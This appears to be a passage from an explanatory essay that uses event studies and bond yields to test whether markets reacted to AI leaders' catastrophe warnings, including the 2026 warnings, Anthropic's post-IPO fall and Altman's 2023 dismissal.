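The researcher then checks whether 2.5% is unusual for this share. If the errors in its predicted daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the share differs from its expected return by at least 2.5% on about one day in five, even without a speech. A single fall of this size is therefore weak evidence that the speech lowered the share price.

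Even a larger abnormal return would not measure the optimism premium, because a warning may frighten investors away from every AI company. If the company whose leader gave the speech had an abnormal return of −2.5%, and a rival with a reassuring leader had one of −2% on the same day, only half a percentage point of the fall would be specific to the first company. The two companies would also have to be in similar businesses, since the gap could otherwise reflect differences in what they sell.

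A wider window captures the reactions of slower investors but includes more unrelated news. Over four days, the standard deviation of the errors in this example doubles to 4%.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

Anthropic, the company at the centre of the September 2026 warnings, had no listed shares that month, so any test of the market's reaction has to use other companies' shares.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Jacob Coxon's resignation at 3:33 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 9 September, six hours before trading opened. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, had replied that Coxon was correct. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*, writes that CNBC reported around midday that an Anthropic safety lead put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

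Nvidia fell 1.4%, the S&P 500 0.39% and the Nasdaq composite 0.64%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Leads a Broad Market Retreat* (2026) linked the selling to expectations of an interest rate rise. If Nvidia had the same β of 1.5 and standard deviation of 2% as the share in the example, its abnormal return was about −0.8%, which is within normal daily variation.

The market was falling before the resignation made the news. The S&P 500 lost another 0.6% on Thursday, its fourth loss in a row, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) attributed the drop to oil prices. On Friday the index regained about 0.9%, leaving it roughly 0.2% below its level before the first reports of Coxon's warning. Phillips, who owns Nvidia shares, thought the AI trade had "barely blinked". He pointed out that Anthropic, while sounding the alarm, had committed to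 buying a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing power.

Amodei's essay got a much bigger response. He published it on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk backed him before markets reopened. On Monday Nvidia fell 3.4%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.5% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). On the same assumptions as before, Nvidia's abnormal return was −2.7%. An abnormal return that large, up or down, would occur on roughly one day in six.

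That calculation understates the evidence, because other chipmakers' shares fell as well. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6% that morning, and an index of semiconductor shares was down almost 6%. One company's bad luck does not move a whole industry, so investors had clearly learned something they thought was bad for chipmakers.

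They do not seem to have concluded that humanity was in more danger. Several of the largest AI companies rose:

| Share | Leader's message | Move on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reassuring (Huang) | −3.4% at the close |
| Meta | Reassuring (Zuckerberg) | about +1.4% in the morning |
| Alphabet | Mixed (Hassabis warns, Pichai has stressed the risk of missing out) | almost +2% in the morning |
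| SpaceX | Warning (Musk) | −2% at the close |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | Warning (Altman, at OpenAI) | −10.7% at the close in Tokyo |

The share price moves fit what each company buys and sells better than what its leader says about risk. The moves at Meta, SpaceX and SoftBank are consistent with investors punishing leaders who warned, but Nvidia's is not, since no one in the industry reassures more firmly than Huang. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the suppliers of data centres far more than the companies that pay for them. If progress slowed, he said, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue would keep coming in while their spending fell.

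Meta's and Alphabet's gains appear to have lasted through the day. The communication services sector, which includes both, closed up 2.79%, while technology fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

The rise in software shares is even harder to explain as a response to fear of extinction. Investors had been selling these shares for months because AI might put the companies out of business. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, Autodesk rose 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. If shareholders had thought everyone was more likely to die, software shares should have fallen too. They rose because a slower AI industry would give software companies more time.

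Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could catch up. A warning could therefore help a rival with a reassuring leader. But Zuckerberg would gain this advantage by refusing to slow down, and he would gain it even if he gave the same speeches as Amodei. Luria doubted that any laboratory was slowing down yet, because none had announced a halt to training.

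Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic. That morning, Amazon was down about 1.6% while Alphabet was up almost 2%. Both have businesses far larger than their holdings in Anthropic, so neither move is much of a guide to what investors would have done with Anthropic's own shares.

SoftBank's fall is the largest in the table, but it is the least useful evidence of how investors reacted to Amodei's essay. In an interview published the same weekend, Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list, which delayed SoftBank's chance to sell its OpenAI shares. SoftBank's shareholders therefore had a reason to sell that was unrelated to the essay.

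Other news affected the whole market. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Rate rises hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many AI companies.

Investors did not stay out of the market for long after the September warnings. *S&P 500, Nasdaq Outperform in Historically Tough September* (Venema, 2026) notes that both indexes did well for a month when shares often struggle. The S&P 500 then set a record on 6 October, judging by ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). An index of 500 companies is only a rough measure of what people think of AI laboratories, but it does rule out a lasting panic about extinction.

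### Anthropic's fall below its offer price

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on Tuesday 24 November, their fourth day of trading, and closed at $81.91, below the IPO price of $83. The same day, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The timing alone does not show that the Axios report affected the share price.

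The date of the Axios report is not enough to tell whether it came before the fall in Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026), published at 10:07 a.m. New York time, 37 minutes after trading began, reported the shares down 5.4% at $82.78. If the Axios report appeared before the opening bell, it could have contributed to that drop. If it appeared later in the morning, most of the day's net loss had already happened.

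The shares also recovered while the report was circulating. Dina's figures imply that they had closed at about $87.50 on Monday:

$82.78 ÷ (1 − 0.054) ≈ $87.50

From there they lost almost $12 at their lowest point, then regained more than half of it by the close, for a net fall of 6.4%. Investors frightened by what Anthropic's staff believed had no obvious reason to feel better by the afternoon.

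Analysts offered other explanations. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management thought the shares had probably been overpriced at the listing, like most new shares. Fiona Cincotta of StoneX worried that slower data-centre construction would hold back Anthropic's development. Ives said the shares remained bumpy "as investors add risk to other names", though Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) concluded that the cause was not immediately clear. Faridi pointed to the nearly $2 billion of stock that Anthropic's seven founders had sold. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of it. Some shareholders may have taken the sales as a sign of what the founders thought the shares were worth.

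A proper event study of this fall is impossible because estimating β takes months of prices, and Anthropic had only two close-to-close returns before 24 November. The result also depends on which companies Anthropic is compared with. CNBC reported that most large technology companies involved in AI rose that day, which would make Anthropic's abnormal return worse than −6.4%. But Anthropic's fall was unremarkable compared with that of Nvidia, which was down more than 7% by midday after jumping more than 30% on Monday, when Huang returned as chief executive.

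Option prices give a rough idea of what counted as normal. Traders were paying for options as if Anthropic's shares would have a yearly volatility of 96%. Dividing by the square root of the roughly 252 trading days in a year turns that into a daily figure:

96% ÷ √252 ≈ 6.0%

A fall of 6.4% was therefore close to a typical day's movement. The volatility figure had risen during the sell-off, so the fall looks slightly more ordinary than it would have against Monday night's figure. Still, in the two sessions before the Axios story, the shares had dropped from $97.17 to about $87.50, an average of 5.1% a day.

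Even if the fall in share prices were clearly linked to the Axios report, that would not show that investors feared catastrophe. Anthropic can't sell a model that staff think is too dangerous to release, and a shareholder could have sold shares for that reason alone.

Traders disagreed about what would happen in December. The largest single options trade, worth $7.5 million, would pay off only if the shares fell to about $68 by the middle of the month. Another buyer spent $2.2 million on a bet that they would reach about $92 by 15 January.

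The next obvious test came on 30 November, when Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development. But MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of that day's close, and funds that copy those indexes buy the shares regardless of what chief executives say. One estimate was that such funds could end up buying as much as 30% of the shares Anthropic had offered. Their purchases could have pushed the price up while the warning pushed it down. Amodei also announced the delay to his next model at the same time. A small movement in Anthropic's shares at the start of December would therefore be weak evidence of what investors thought of his message.

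### Altman's dismissal in 2023

Microsoft, which has decades of price history, had a large stake in OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, about half an hour before the market closed, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people assumed that directors worried about safety had removed him for moving too fast. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for the next few days, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the reason.

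If investors reward leaders who downplay catastrophe, an apparent victory for the cautious side should have lowered Microsoft's share price, and Altman's reinstatement should have raised it. The last column below is Microsoft's stock return minus the market's, which assumes a β of 1 for simplicity.

| Trading day | News | Microsoft | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman | −1.7% | +0.1% | −1.8 points |
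| 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire him | +2.1% | +0.7% | +1.3 points |
| 21 November | Talks about his return to OpenAI | −1.2% | −0.2% | −1.0 points |
| 22 November | OpenAI agrees to take him back | +1.3% | +0.4% | +0.9 points |

The differences on the first and last days are in the direction the reassurance view predicts. But Microsoft's shares were already down on the Friday before the announcement, and differences of one or two points are common even for Microsoft.

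The first fall also seems too large to be explained by Microsoft's stake in OpenAI alone. Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion, so it lost roughly $50 billion when its shares fell 1.8% within half an hour. Investors were then discussing a valuation of about $86 billion for the whole of OpenAI, and Microsoft reportedly had a claim to up to 49% of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm, a share worth at most about $43 billion. Shareholders may also have feared for Microsoft's own products, which relied on OpenAI's models, but ordinary noise probably accounts for part of the drop.

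Monday's recovery is more revealing. Microsoft's shares rose to a record close even though Altman was still out of OpenAI and the directors who had dismissed him were still in charge. They rose because Satya Nadella had said that Altman, Greg Brockman and their colleagues would join Microsoft. Shareholders seem to have cared about keeping the people who could build the models. They would have had the same reason to want them if Altman had spent the weekend repeating what he had said about extinction earlier that year.

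### Ten years of news about AI risks

Single episodes are hard to interpret because so much else happens on the same day. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) instead uses a decade of news and thousands of companies to test whether shares that are sensitive to news about a type of AI risk earn different returns from shares that are not. If investors dislike exposure to a risk, they pay less for the exposed shares, so buyers of those shares earn more on average.

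Shen searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one word about AI and one about risk. Software sorted them into 18 topics by which words tend to appear together. Shen then read the 20 most typical articles in each topic, using an OpenAI model as a second reader, and dropped four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 discussed harm from AI.

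Shen then labelled the remaining 14 topics by comparing their most common words with the seven categories of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks. Four categories matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each of these, Shen measured how much the newspaper wrote about that kind of risk each day, and used only the part of the measure that the previous day's coverage did not predict.

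Shen estimated how each company's shares responded to these surprises. Each month, Shen sorted the companies into five groups, from least to most sensitive, and tracked the return from buying the most sensitive group and selling the least sensitive one short. Part of that return comes from well-known patterns, such as small companies outperforming large ones. The rest is called alpha, the long-run counterpart of an abnormal return.

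Of the four categories, only misinformation showed a consistent effect. Companies sensitive to it earned an alpha of 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or about 6% to 7% a year. Shen also ran 30 versions of a second method, which compared all the companies at once, and found an effect only for misinformation, in every version.

The result for the five groups is weaker than the headline suggests. The gap in returns was 0.43% a month before adjusting for the well-known patterns, and it was not statistically significant. Shen recalculated the alpha 75 ways and found it significant in 24 of them, but only ten met the usual 5% threshold. The companies' sensitivity was also unstable. The gap in sensitivity between the most and least sensitive groups shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen sorted them, so it is not obvious that investors were being paid for sensitivity to misinformation news.

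The misinformation measure came from a single topic, about elections, government and regulation, and it also has little to do with lies. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders on AI, and Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. Companies that were investing heavily were the most sensitive to it, which makes sense if they have the most to gain from knowing the rules. This fits the view that investors price the nearer consequences of AI, such as new laws.

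None of this tests catastrophe warnings. Shen's system safety category, which covers dangerous failures of AI systems, matched none of the topics the software found, so the paper could not measure or test it. The collection certainly included articles about extinction, and Shen uses a headline about a "godfather of AI" who feared human extinction as an example of an obvious AI risk story. But these articles were too few, or their vocabulary was too mixed, for the software to give them their own topic. The malicious use category includes some routes to mass death, though its peaks came from propaganda, surveillance and drones.

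The paper would also have missed a quick reaction. To avoid giving investors information they didn't yet have, Shen matched each day's news with the next trading day's returns. If a warning appeared on a Tuesday morning and the shares fell by lunchtime, the fall would not count as a reaction to that warning. The articles stop in December 2025, nine months before Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### What bond yields add

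Bonds avoid some of these problems, because in standard models a higher chance of extinction raises interest rates whichever company is to blame. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that AI was about to transform the economy or end humanity, long-term yields should have risen, but on average they fell and stayed lower for weeks.

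Andrews and Farboodi read this as a sign that investors had lowered their forecasts of economic growth, or had come to think extreme outcomes less likely. Those outcomes include both extinction and unlimited plenty, and changes in yields don't show which one investors were reconsidering. A new model could make investors both less worried about extinction and more disappointed about growth. The paper also studies model releases, not warnings, and it covers only a small number of them over two years when wars, elections and a great deal of inflation news could also have moved yields.

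The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much Amodei's essay changed investors' view of extinction risk. The ten-year yield rose from 4.96% on Friday to 4.98% on Monday, 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the essay. In the earlier example, raising the chance of extinction within 20 years from 18% to 20% added about 0.12 percentage points to the yearly risk, and so to interest rates. Even if the essay caused the whole 0.02-point rise, investors who had put the chance at 18% would have moved only to about 18.3%. Oil prices and expectations of a rate increase were also rising that day, so the essay's effect was probably smaller, unless something else was pulling yields down.

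### What a null result can show

None of these episodes clearly showed that investors marked down a company because its leader warned of catastrophe. How strongly this counts against such an effect depends on how large the effect would have to be to show up in these episodes.

With one event, an effect has to be about 2.8 times the share's ordinary unexplained daily movement for a researcher to have an 80% chance of finding it. Averaging over several unrelated events helps, but slowly, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of their number:

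| Typical unexplained daily movement | Smallest effect one event would usually reveal | Events needed to find a 3% effect | Events needed to find a 1% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (a large, established company) | 5.6% | 4 | 32 |
| 6% (Anthropic in late November 2026) | 16.8% | 32 | 283 |

A sudden loss of a quarter of Anthropic's value would have stood out from its ordinary daily swings, but a loss of 5%, or about $75 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion, usually would not have.

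Waiting for more warnings may not solve this. Event studies measure how prices respond to news, and Amodei's warnings contain less news each time he repeats them. His hundredth warning could leave the price unchanged even if earlier ones had lowered it sharply.

A share price may also stay flat because two strong reactions cancel out, with some shareholders selling in fear while others buy because the technology sounds powerful. Comparing companies can help only if they would gain equally from the technology, which was clearly not true of chipmakers, cloud companies and software companies on 14 September.

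The most informative event would be an unexpected change of message from the head of a company with a long share-price history and no other news that day. Mark Zuckerberg warning Meta's shareholders that AI might cause a catastrophe would be close to ideal.
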